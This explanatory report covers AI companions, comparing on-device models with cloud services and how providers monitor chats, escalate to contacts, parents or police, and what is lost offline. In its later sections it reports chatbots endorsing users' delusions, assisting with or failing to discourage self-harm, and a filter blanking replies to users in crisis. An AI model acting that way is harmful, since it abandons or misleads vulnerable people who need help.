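# On-device privacy and provider safety monitoring for AI companions

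## What AI companions are and where their conversations are processed

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for an ongoing personal relationship or for emotional support. The idea dates back at least to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies. Current companions run on large language models, which generate a new reply to whatever the user types, and many can use details the user shared weeks earlier.

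Some companies sell chatbots for companionship. Character.AI offers conversations with customisable characters. Replika offers a personal friend or partner, and about half of its users in 2022 had a romantic relationship with it. Wysa guides people through exercises for anxiety and has a button that connects them to crisis services. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, gives these examples and notes that people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as companions. Their developers did not design them for companionship, but they chat in a human tone and most do not avoid personal subjects.

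Whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion depends on the definition. The CHAT Act, a bill before Congress, would cover only software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, which would seem to exclude ChatGPT. A definition based on use would include ChatGPT when someone confides in it every night. This wider definition is more useful for questions of privacy and safety because the conversations are just as intimate whether or not the software was built for companionship.

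Estimates of how many people have a companion vary for the same reason. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), based on a February survey, found that 4% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University put the figure at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but it counted anyone who had used a language model for social, emotional or personal purposes. Pew's numbers are probably closer to what most people would mean by a companion, and they are still not small. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that some companion services report tens of millions of active users.

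The model behind a companion usually runs on a computer belonging to a company, the provider, which can read, store or act on the conversations. It can also run on the user's own phone or laptop, in which case it is called an on-device, or local, model.

### Weights, memory and quantisation

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer set during training. To produce a reply, a program converts the user's message into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplying and adding, and gets a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

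This arithmetic doesn't require the internet. If the weights and the program are both on a phone, the phone can answer in flight mode. It needs a connection to download the weights, and later for updates or for extras such as web search.

What it does need is memory. The computer normally has to load the entire model before it can reply, as Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* explains, and Raschka, who writes about running models on limited hardware, gives the rule for how much space that takes:

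memory for weights ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 8 billion parameters is a moderate size for home use. If the computer stores each parameter in 16 bits (2 bytes), the parameters take up 16 GB, which is more memory than most phones have. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 4 GB. A good phone can hold that, though the system and other apps also need memory.

Going from 16 bits to 4 is an example of quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns and four bits allow only 16, so the software has to round each weight to one of 16 values, as in the 4-bit format that UW-Madison's *Understanding Quantization and Precision* describes. According to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, compressing a finished model often makes it worse, so Google simulated the rounding while training its Gemma 4 models, which let them adjust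 to the lost precision. Google then got the smallest Gemma 4 down to about 1 GB by cutting some parts to 2 bits.

Running a model takes somewhat more memory than the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. For the Gemma 4 model with 12 billion parameters, that formula gives 24 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 6 GB at 4 bits, but Google lists 26.7 GB and 6.7 GB because it adds an allowance for loading. The text of the conversation takes up additional memory, and more of it as the chat gets longer, which is a constraint for a companion that someone talks to for hours.

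A phone can run a model without loading all of it. Apple has a 20-billion-parameter phone model that stays in flash storage, where photos are also kept, and the phone loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters it needs for a given request. More ordinary models of 2 to 7 billion parameters already run on modern smartphones, according to *MindGap* (2026), which proposes an on-device conversational aid for post-traumatic stress disorder.

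### One message by four routes

Suppose a user types to an AI companion, "I don't see the point of tomorrow." The message might be a complaint about work or a warning sign of suicide. Who sees it, and who could help, depends largely on whether the model runs on the user's device or on the provider's servers.

In an ordinary cloud service, the app encrypts the message and sends it to the provider. The provider's server decrypts it, runs the model on it, sends back a reply and usually stores both the message and the reply. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes encryption in transit between the user and OpenAI, and at rest on the company's disks. This protects the message from someone who intercepts network traffic or steals a disk, but not from OpenAI, because the model has to work on readable text. End-to-end encryption, which only the endpoints of a conversation can undo, would not hide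 the message from the provider either, since the provider is one of the endpoints. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes such messages as sitting in the cloud as plain text, open to inspection or storage.

The provider then decides who can read the conversations. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and outside contractors to open a user's chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models (unless the user has opted out), and it logs each access. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it keeps the chat for security or legal reasons or has already separated the text from the account. It may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Replika promises that no people read or answer messages on its chatbot's behalf, but users have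 to take this on trust.

A provider in this position can do three things for safety. It can detect misuse, such as a request for help in hurting another person. It can respond to a crisis through escalation, which means passing a flagged conversation to a human reviewer, a relative, a crisis service or the police. The recipient may also be a trusted contact, someone the user named in advance for this purpose. Finally, it can make policy updates, which change the rules or the model for all users at once. Provider monitoring is the automated and human checking of conversations, together with what the provider does as a result. If the system flagged the user above, who was only grumbling about work, that would be a false positive.

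**A cloud service with confidential computing.** The message still goes to a company's server, but it is processed inside sealed hardware designed to stop the server's operator from reading it. In the protocol that Biderman and colleagues built, the user's device and the sealed part of the server, called the enclave, agree on a temporary secret key. The hardware also supplies a cryptographic proof that it is genuine and running in its protected mode. The device encrypts and signs the message and adds a single-use number so that nobody can record the message and resend it later. Only the enclave decrypts the message. The model runs inside the enclave, and the reply comes back encrypted.

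In May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat for its assistant on WhatsApp and in its own AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that not even Meta can read these conversations, that Meta does not save them, and that messages disappear by default. Apple makes a similar promise for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Both companies still choose the model and can replace it or switch it off.

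When an app or phone system has a built-in local model, the message stays on the phone. Android has a system service, AICore, that runs a small Google model called Gemini Nano. An app passes the message to AICore, and the phone's chip computes the reply. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, this works without an internet connection on Android 14 and later, though the features vary by device. Apple builds a 3-billion-parameter model into its systems.

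An app can also include its own model. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid with three small models inside the app, each compressed to between 1 and 2 GB. EmoSApp, an emotional-support app for students, is closer to a companion. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that EmoSApp runs entirely offline and keeps its chat logs on the phone.

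However, the user does not control the model in this arrangement. AICore manages updates to Gemini Nano and installs them in the background, according to Google's *Gemini Nano*. A company can therefore change how a companion talks without seeing anything the user has written to it. The company can also add or change a guard model, a separate classifier that checks messages to or from a chatbot for unsafe content.

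**Some companions run on an open-weight model that the user downloads.** Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of such a model. For example, a user can get Gemma 4 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and run it on a laptop with a free program such as LM Studio or llama.cpp. The user then writes a standing instruction that describes the companion's name, history and manner, and starts talking. The laptop does all the processing, so the message about tomorrow never leaves it.

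The user can also retrain the model. In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, Cersosimo (2026) adapted five models of up to 3 billion parameters on the kind of hardware hobbyists can buy or rent, by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The most improved model gained almost 27 percentage points on a multiple-choice test. The study used narrow classification tasks unrelated to companionship, so it shows that retraining is affordable but not that it makes a good companion.

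Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of a model. If Google stopped distributing Gemma 4, the copies already on people's laptops would keep working. By contrast, when Google shut down two of its hosted models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, on June 1, 2026, any app that relied on them had to switch to another model.

| Arrangement | Who can read the conversation | Who can change the model | Who can cut off access | Who could call for help |
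|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | The user; the provider's systems and authorised staff and contractors | The provider | The provider | The user; the provider |
| Cloud service with confidential computing | The user; not the provider, if the sealed hardware works as intended | The provider | The provider | The user; the provider only if the sealed software can send out an alert |
| Built-in local model | The user and anyone who can unlock the device; the developer if the app uploads chats | The app developer or the maker of the phone system | The app developer or the maker of the phone system, through an update | The user; the app only if its developer gave it that function and the phone has a connection |
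| Downloaded open-weight model | The user and anyone who can unlock the device | The user | No outsider, once the user has a copy | The user, or someone nearby who notices |

### How a "local" app can still send data out

The last two rows of the table hold only if the software around the model keeps the conversation on the device. "Local" describes only where the computation takes place. The app's developer decides what the app does with the text before or afterwards.

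Some apps use a local model only part of the time. Google's *Hybrid inference* describes a developer setting called "prefer on-device", which makes an app try the model on the phone first and automatically send the request to a Gemini model in the cloud if the phone's model is unavailable or unsupported. Two friends could install the same companion app, one on a new phone and one on an old phone, and only the one with the new phone would have a private conversation, though they might not notice any difference. Developers can also make the cloud the first choice and the phone the fallback, according to Google's *Build hybrid and on-device experiences with Firebase AI Logic*.

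An app can also compute every reply on the phone and upload the chat later, perhaps so that the user can continue it on a tablet. The phone's automatic backup may copy the chat history to a cloud account. Many apps send their developers usage data and crash reports. Even without any chat text, a record that someone opened a companion app at 3 a.m. eleven nights in a row is revealing. A developer could also add client-side scanning, in which software checks content on the user's device and reports matches to someone else.

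Switching the phone to flight mode is a quick way to test whether the model runs on the device, since a cloud model will stop answering. Passing this test does not guarantee that the conversation is private, because an app that works offline can store what it has collected and send it when the connection returns. A user who wants to be sure has to keep the app off the network altogether or monitor what it transmits.

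## How providers detect danger and decide whom to tell

A provider that can read a message such as "I don't see the point of tomorrow" still has to pick it out from hundreds of millions of others, work out what the user meant and decide whether to tell anyone else. OpenAI has described in some detail how it does this for ChatGPT. Almost all of the available information comes from the company itself, so it is a better guide to the intended process than to what happens in practice.

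### Automated flags and human review

Providers first screen content with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching among its tools. A classifier scores how likely a message is to belong to a category such as "threat of violence", and the company chooses the score at which it raises a flag. A lower cut-off catches more real threats but produces more false positives. Hash-matching turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known harmful files, so it catches copies but cannot recognise a new threat. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company's classifiers had sometimes underrated how serious a message was and failed to block content they should have blocked.

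ChatGPT's own reply is a separate safeguard. OpenAI trains the model to recognise suicidal intent and suggest a crisis line (988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK), which doesn't require an employee to read the conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that this training can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. This weakness is worrying in a companion because people normally have long conversations with one.

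When the software flags a conversation, trained staff review the flagged passage, the messages around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. A reviewer would probably dismiss the message about tomorrow if the user had spent the previous hour complaining about a manager, but not if the user had said goodbye to the chatbot the night before.

The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI reserves that investigation for a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. Its investigators rate the risk using "structured criteria", which the company did not list.

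For a serious violation, such as using ChatGPT to plan an attack, OpenAI disables the user's account, may close their other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal the ban. Most cases of violent content end at this stage, without involving anyone besides OpenAI and the user.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced some milder measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information that could be misused. OpenAI did not define those warning signs, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

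### Carrying warning signs between conversations

A user might write on Monday about wanting to hurt a former colleague, then open a new chat on Thursday to ask how to find someone's home address. The question looks ordinary if the model has no record of the first conversation.

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations, written by a model trained for safety work. ChatGPT can consult them later if a serious safety concern comes up. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the notes as separate from ChatGPT's general memory and kept "only for a limited time", without specifying how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it.

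OpenAI tested the summaries, along with changes to the model's training, on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the safe response that the testers wanted. In tests that ran across several conversations, that rate improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In single long conversations, it improved by 16% and 50% respectively, though those gains probably came more from the training than from the summaries, since the model's context already included the earlier messages.

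These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, the model would still fail four times out of ten. The figures also come from internal tests on simulated conversations, so they don't show whether real users came to less harm.

OpenAI also had the summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some evidently contained mistakes, which can carry over into the user's later conversations.

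### Telling a trusted contact

At this stage, the company has not alerted anyone outside it. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out on May 7, 2026, lets an adult choose someone to be alerted to possible danger.

The feature is off until the user sets it up. The user names one adult, such as a sister, and provides her email address and preferably her phone number. She gets an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept. If she declines or does not answer, the user can ask someone else.

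OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the next steps. If the software detects what may be a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the sister and suggests ways to start a conversation with her. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they think the concern may be serious, the sister receives a short message by email, by text or in the app. It tells her that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks her to check in. She does not receive a transcript or any details of the chat.

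Telling the user first lets them call their trusted contact before OpenAI writes to that person, and they don't find out later that the company did so without telling them. According to OpenAI's help page for the feature, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user who gets no such warning can assume that no human will review the conversation under this feature and that the contact won't be notified. But the warning also gives a user who doesn't want help time to remove the contact, which OpenAI allows at any point.

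Although an hour is quick for a human review, it is slow for someone in immediate danger. The sister may also be asleep, and OpenAI tells users not to treat the feature as an emergency service. The launch announcement referred to self-harm in general, but the help page describes a narrower trigger, talk of suicide. Under that wording, someone who injures themselves without wanting to die might not qualify.

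The biggest limitation of this feature is that users need someone to name. It doesn't help people who turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to.

### Telling a parent

For teenagers, safety alerts can go to a parent. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, require the parent and teenager to link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept. Safety alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked.

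OpenAI's parental controls originally covered signs that a teenager might be thinking about self-harm. A small team reviewed each case and contacted the parent if it saw "acute distress". OpenAI accepted that this would sometimes cause false alarms, but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent (announcement in Swedish, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, "Introducing parental controls", 2025).

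Reviewers can now also notify a parent about behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Since July 13, 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it bans a linked account for violent activity. The company says it does not intend those alerts for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says the company added them on advice from Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, so that families could step in early. In October, OpenAI was also working on alerts for temporary pauses.

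As with Trusted Contact, the parent gets a brief description of the problem but no transcript. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but doing so alerts the parent, which makes it harder for a teenager to opt out quietly than for an adult.

OpenAI also estimates users' ages from signals such as their behaviour, and gives anyone it believes to be under 18 a more restricted version of ChatGPT. But if a 15-year-old has never linked their account to a parent's, OpenAI may correctly identify them as a child and still have no parent's email address to send an alert to.

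Meta introduced a similar alert on July 16, 2026, three days after OpenAI's expansion. *Meta will alert parents is their teens discuss self harm* (Moon, 2026) reports that the alert tells parents if their teenagers discuss self-harm with Meta's AI. Meta's alerts about self-harm are now roughly where OpenAI's were in September 2025. An alert that relied on Meta's staff reading conversations could not work in Incognito Chat, which Meta says it cannot read.

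### When OpenAI calls the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

By April 2026, OpenAI's wording was firmer, saying "we notify law enforcement" when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company had also made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to report it. This change is substantial because people planning violence have little reason to tell a chatbot all three.

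| Concern | August 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An adult may harm themselves | ChatGPT suggests crisis lines; OpenAI does not tell the police | ChatGPT suggests crisis lines; OpenAI may also notify a trusted contact, if the user has one |
| A teenager may harm themselves | ChatGPT suggests crisis lines, with stricter blocking of harmful content | OpenAI may also notify a linked parent, including about signs of disordered eating |
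| An adult may harm others | Human review, a possible ban, and possible police referral for an imminent threat of serious physical harm | Police referral for an imminent and credible risk, even without a stated target, means and time; ChatGPT is also gaining the ability to end chats |
| A teenager may harm others | The same process as for an adult | The same process, plus an alert to a linked parent if OpenAI bans the account |

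The rule on self-harm may have an exception for teenagers. When OpenAI launched parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact police or other emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Its later accounts of police referrals mention only harm to others.

A referral can pass through several agencies. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian case in which OpenAI gave information about a user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested the user, a 36-year-old farmer, on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's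 replies. If so, the police still received far more of the conversation than a trusted contact or a parent would.

### Tumbler Ridge

The case that put the most pressure on OpenAI's policy on alerting police began in June 2025. Over several days, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. This account comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes the original *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", in the words of a later lawsuit.

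The case then went to human reviewers, and about a dozen employees discussed it. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm to others and recommended telling the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed this one.

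On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. The Next Web reported that 27 people were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. Reviewers in June 2025 had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral. She wrote that OpenAI would report the same account to the police under its newer criteria. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

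O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". That work probably started before February, so the looser criteria may not have been simply a response to the shooting. She did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have alerted the police to the June conversations in time, though nobody knows whether the police would have acted on them or could have prevented the attack.

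In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

OpenAI and the people suing it still dispute who made the decision in June 2025. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and people who were at the school filed another 30 complaints on September 2. The newer complaints allege that OpenAI's safety investigators recommended a referral and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) also reports the company's denial. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the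 head of global affairs had no part in the decision, that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no role in such cases.

This dispute matters beyond the lawsuits because OpenAI's published process covers reviewers, structured criteria and expert advice but doesn't specify who makes the final decision when the reviewers disagree. A lower threshold would have less effect if someone with other priorities could overrule the people applying it.

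Outsiders may not get an answer soon. OpenAI is challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In November it asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Some of the content is already public, since *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quoted several of ChatGPT's replies to her.

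### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also reports some users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) uses press reports to describe two cases about six weeks apart.

In August 2026, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic banned him and contacted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. He told a local news site that he had been joking. As of early September, the police had not arrested him.

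In the second case, a Florida woman chatting with Claude threatened to shoot up the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she mentioned having a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a team of reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Anthropic follows the same sequence as OpenAI, from software to reviewer to police. But Brinsa found no published threshold for a referral, and no account of who decides or how quickly. Anthropic's policies set out only what the company may do. A user who treats Claude as a diary therefore has less information than a ChatGPT user for guessing which entries might reach the police, although OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard also leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

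### What each step needs

These steps depend on the data a provider has on its servers and the people it employs. Classifiers and human reviewers both need messages they can read, and reviewers need the rest of the conversation too. For safety summaries, the provider must also keep a history from one session to the next and know that the sessions belong to the same person.

An account usually provides that connection. It also lets the provider ban a user, but a ban achieves little if the provider fails to recognise the same person under a new login, as happened with the second account in Tumbler Ridge.

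To tell anyone else, the provider needs contact details. Trusted Contact requires an email address and the contact's agreement, and a parental alert requires a linked account. The police need enough information to find the user, and someone has to work out which country's police to tell.

Finally, the provider needs trained staff at all hours. The Florida messages arrived before dawn on a Saturday and in the middle of the following night, and OpenAI's one-hour target for Trusted Contact applies whenever a user is in distress. A small companion company could install a ready-made classifier fairly cheaply, but it would find it much harder to pay people to read flagged messages overnight.

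## What stops working when the model runs on the user's device

A provider's safety process starts with a conversation on its own servers. Conversations with a downloaded model don't reach those servers, so most of the process never begins. The example of two people who each run an open-weight model on a laptop shows where it fails.

### A suicidal user

The first user talks to her companion every evening. On Tuesday she says goodbye to it, and on Wednesday she types, "I don't see the point of tomorrow."

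If she were using ChatGPT, a classifier would score the message and might flag it for OpenAI's reviewers, who would read the surrounding messages, see Tuesday's goodbye and probably take it seriously. Her laptop could run a classifier too, but only she would see the flag, and nobody else could open the conversation to review it. Even the model may not have the goodbye in its input, unless the program saves earlier chats and feeds them back to it.

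The steps after review also stop working. A user's sister may have agreed to be her trusted contact on ChatGPT, but the program on the user's laptop has neither the sister's address nor a service for sending messages. If a developer added both, the software would alert the sister without a trained person checking the case first, so she would receive every false alarm. A teenager would have no linked parent, because people can run a downloaded model without creating an account or giving their age.

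The only remaining safeguard is the companion's reply. If it asks whether she is thinking about suicide and suggests calling 988, she can call from her phone. If she is suicidal but it only sympathises about her bad week and changes the subject, no second system will catch the mistake. But if she was only complaining about work, running the model on her laptop has kept a stranger from reading her messages.

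### A user planning violence

The second user writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks how to find someone's home address.

A local model might refuse a request, as ChatGPT might. But the user can then reword it, start again or download a different model, and nobody else will see the pattern in their attempts. Nobody can ban the user or spot them returning under a new login, because they have no account and the model is a file on their disk.

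A provider can report a user to the police only if someone reads the threat and knows who wrote it. If the Florida woman who said she used Claude as a diary had typed her threats into a model on her own laptop, they would have been as private as a diary, and Anthropic would have had nothing to report. The police could still read a saved chat log if they seized the laptop, but they would probably do that only after something else had made them suspicious.

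Local models may also make bans from hosted services less useful. Jesse Van Rootselaar's return to ChatGPT after a ban gave OpenAI a second chance to notice her, but no company would have that chance if a banned user switched to a downloaded model.

### What can remain

A developer's safety training changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over to the downloaded copy. A model trained to suggest a crisis line or refuse to plan an attack can still do so offline. A company that sells a companion app can also build safeguards into the app, such as a word filter, a guard model or a permanent button for a crisis line. Someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get these.

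The controls around a model can make a large difference to how it answers dangerous questions. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, asking each question 100 times through the chatbot's consumer website and 100 times through its API, the connection software developers use, which can lack some of the website's safety controls. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the chatbots gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the APIs. A downloaded model is more like the API version, because whoever installs it has to supply any further controls.

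Hosted filters can also do harm. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 returned a blank reply in 7.5% of attempts in simulated crisis conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning a suicide. The blanks apparently came from a filter in the hosted service, though the researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic or an intermediary ran it. Someone running a local model doesn't face this risk.

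### How open-weight models answer people in crisis

Without a reviewer, the user depends much more on the quality of the replies. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of open-weight and hosted models. The researchers simulated 4,200 conversations between chatbots and 30 invented users, drawing on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions.

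Each invented user came in two versions. Both became more distressed over 16 turns and talked about suicide, self-harm or hurting others in the last four turns. One of them also had a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was sentient or that they had received a spiritual revelation. The researchers tested four open-weight models and two hosted ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. Another language model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human annotators.

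When the user had a delusion, the three smaller open-weight models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B) endorsed it to some extent in 53% to 61% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and the hosted models in fewer than 5%. When the user was distressed but not delusional, all six models stayed below 6%.

The delusions also made some models less likely to point a user in danger towards help. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to professional or social support at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figure fell from an already low 37% to 11%.

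The models could detect the distress. When the researchers told them to rate it, they recorded moderate distress in at least 88% of these final turns, with or without a delusion. They were less likely to suggest help after going along with the user's premise for several replies in a row. This is only a correlation, but it is worrying for AI companions because going along with the user's story is much of what people want from them.

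A model endorsed fewer delusions when it was instructed to check for them and then follow guidance on how to respond. But this depends on the model noticing the delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages.

In these results, the models small enough to fit on a phone were among the least safe. At 4 bits per parameter, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models fit on a good phone, but Qwen3-30B needs about 15 GB and Llama-3.3-70B about 35 GB. However, the two Llama models date from 2024 and GPT-5.5 from 2026, so the comparison partly measures age, and a newer small model might do better.

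*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 stretches of real chat from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers gave each model the original conversation up to a certain message, had it write the next reply, and used another model to score that reply. The table gives some of the results as percentages of replies. Each column covers one behaviour and uses conversations that the researchers chose for it.

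| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Helped with self-harm | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | 1.2% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (hosted) | 4.0% | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (hosted) | 12.3% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (hosted) | 61.9% | 4.5% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (hosted) | 62.3% | 7.0% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight, low reasoning) | 19.4% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
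| Qwen3.5-9B (open-weight, low reasoning) | 9.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the only model in the table that would fit on a phone, endorsed far fewer delusions than Gemini or Grok and never helped with self-harm, but it hardly ever discouraged self-harm either. In a cloud service, a reviewer might step in after such a passive reply. When the model runs on the user's device, there is no reviewer to do so.

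The self-harm figures are rough. The last column comes from 40 stretches of conversation with six people, and not every message in them mentioned suicide. A score of 5.7% doesn't mean the model would fail 94% of suicidal users, but the gap between 5.7% and 70% is still too large to dismiss.

Even the best model, GPT-5.4, did worse in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of its replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They ran this test only on GPT-5.4, so it isn't clear how a small model would perform over months of chat.

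An open-weight model can respond to a crisis about as well as a closed one. Rein and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 crisis conversations. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and specified what a good reply should include. GLM-5, an open-weight model, met 71.2% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and Claude Opus 4.8 met 71.4%, a difference too small to matter. But GLM-5 is far too large for an ordinary laptop. GPT-OSS 120B, which a powerful workstation can run, scored 63.7%. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, mainly because it often failed to detect that the user was in a crisis.

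The hosted models also had plenty of room for improvement. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model of either kind fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one form of help that the clinicians wanted, such as a specific crisis service. In most of those conversations, the model still pointed the user to some kind of human help.

An earlier study, *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), found a similar spread when it tested five models on 2,046 messages, most of them suggesting a mental health crisis. The open-weight DeepSeek-v3.2 and the hosted GPT-5 nano rarely gave harmful replies. The open-weight Llama-4-Scout and the hosted GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast gave them markedly more often. The researchers concluded that safety engineering mattered beyond a model's size or openness.

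*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and Drożdż, 2026) also found failures in both open-weight and proprietary models. DeepSeek-V3, which is open-weight, actively joined in the user's delusion, as did the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest models, which are the easiest to put on a phone. *Menta* (2025), a study of mental health classifiers for phones, found that models with fewer than about 3.8 billion parameters mostly produced blank or random answers unless the researchers trained them for the task. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested more than 40 models and found that small open-weight models were much worse than proprietary ones at spotting suicide risk in Chinese group chats. Many models also missed more cases when the researchers hid obvious keywords, which are absent from messages such as "I don't see the point of tomorrow."

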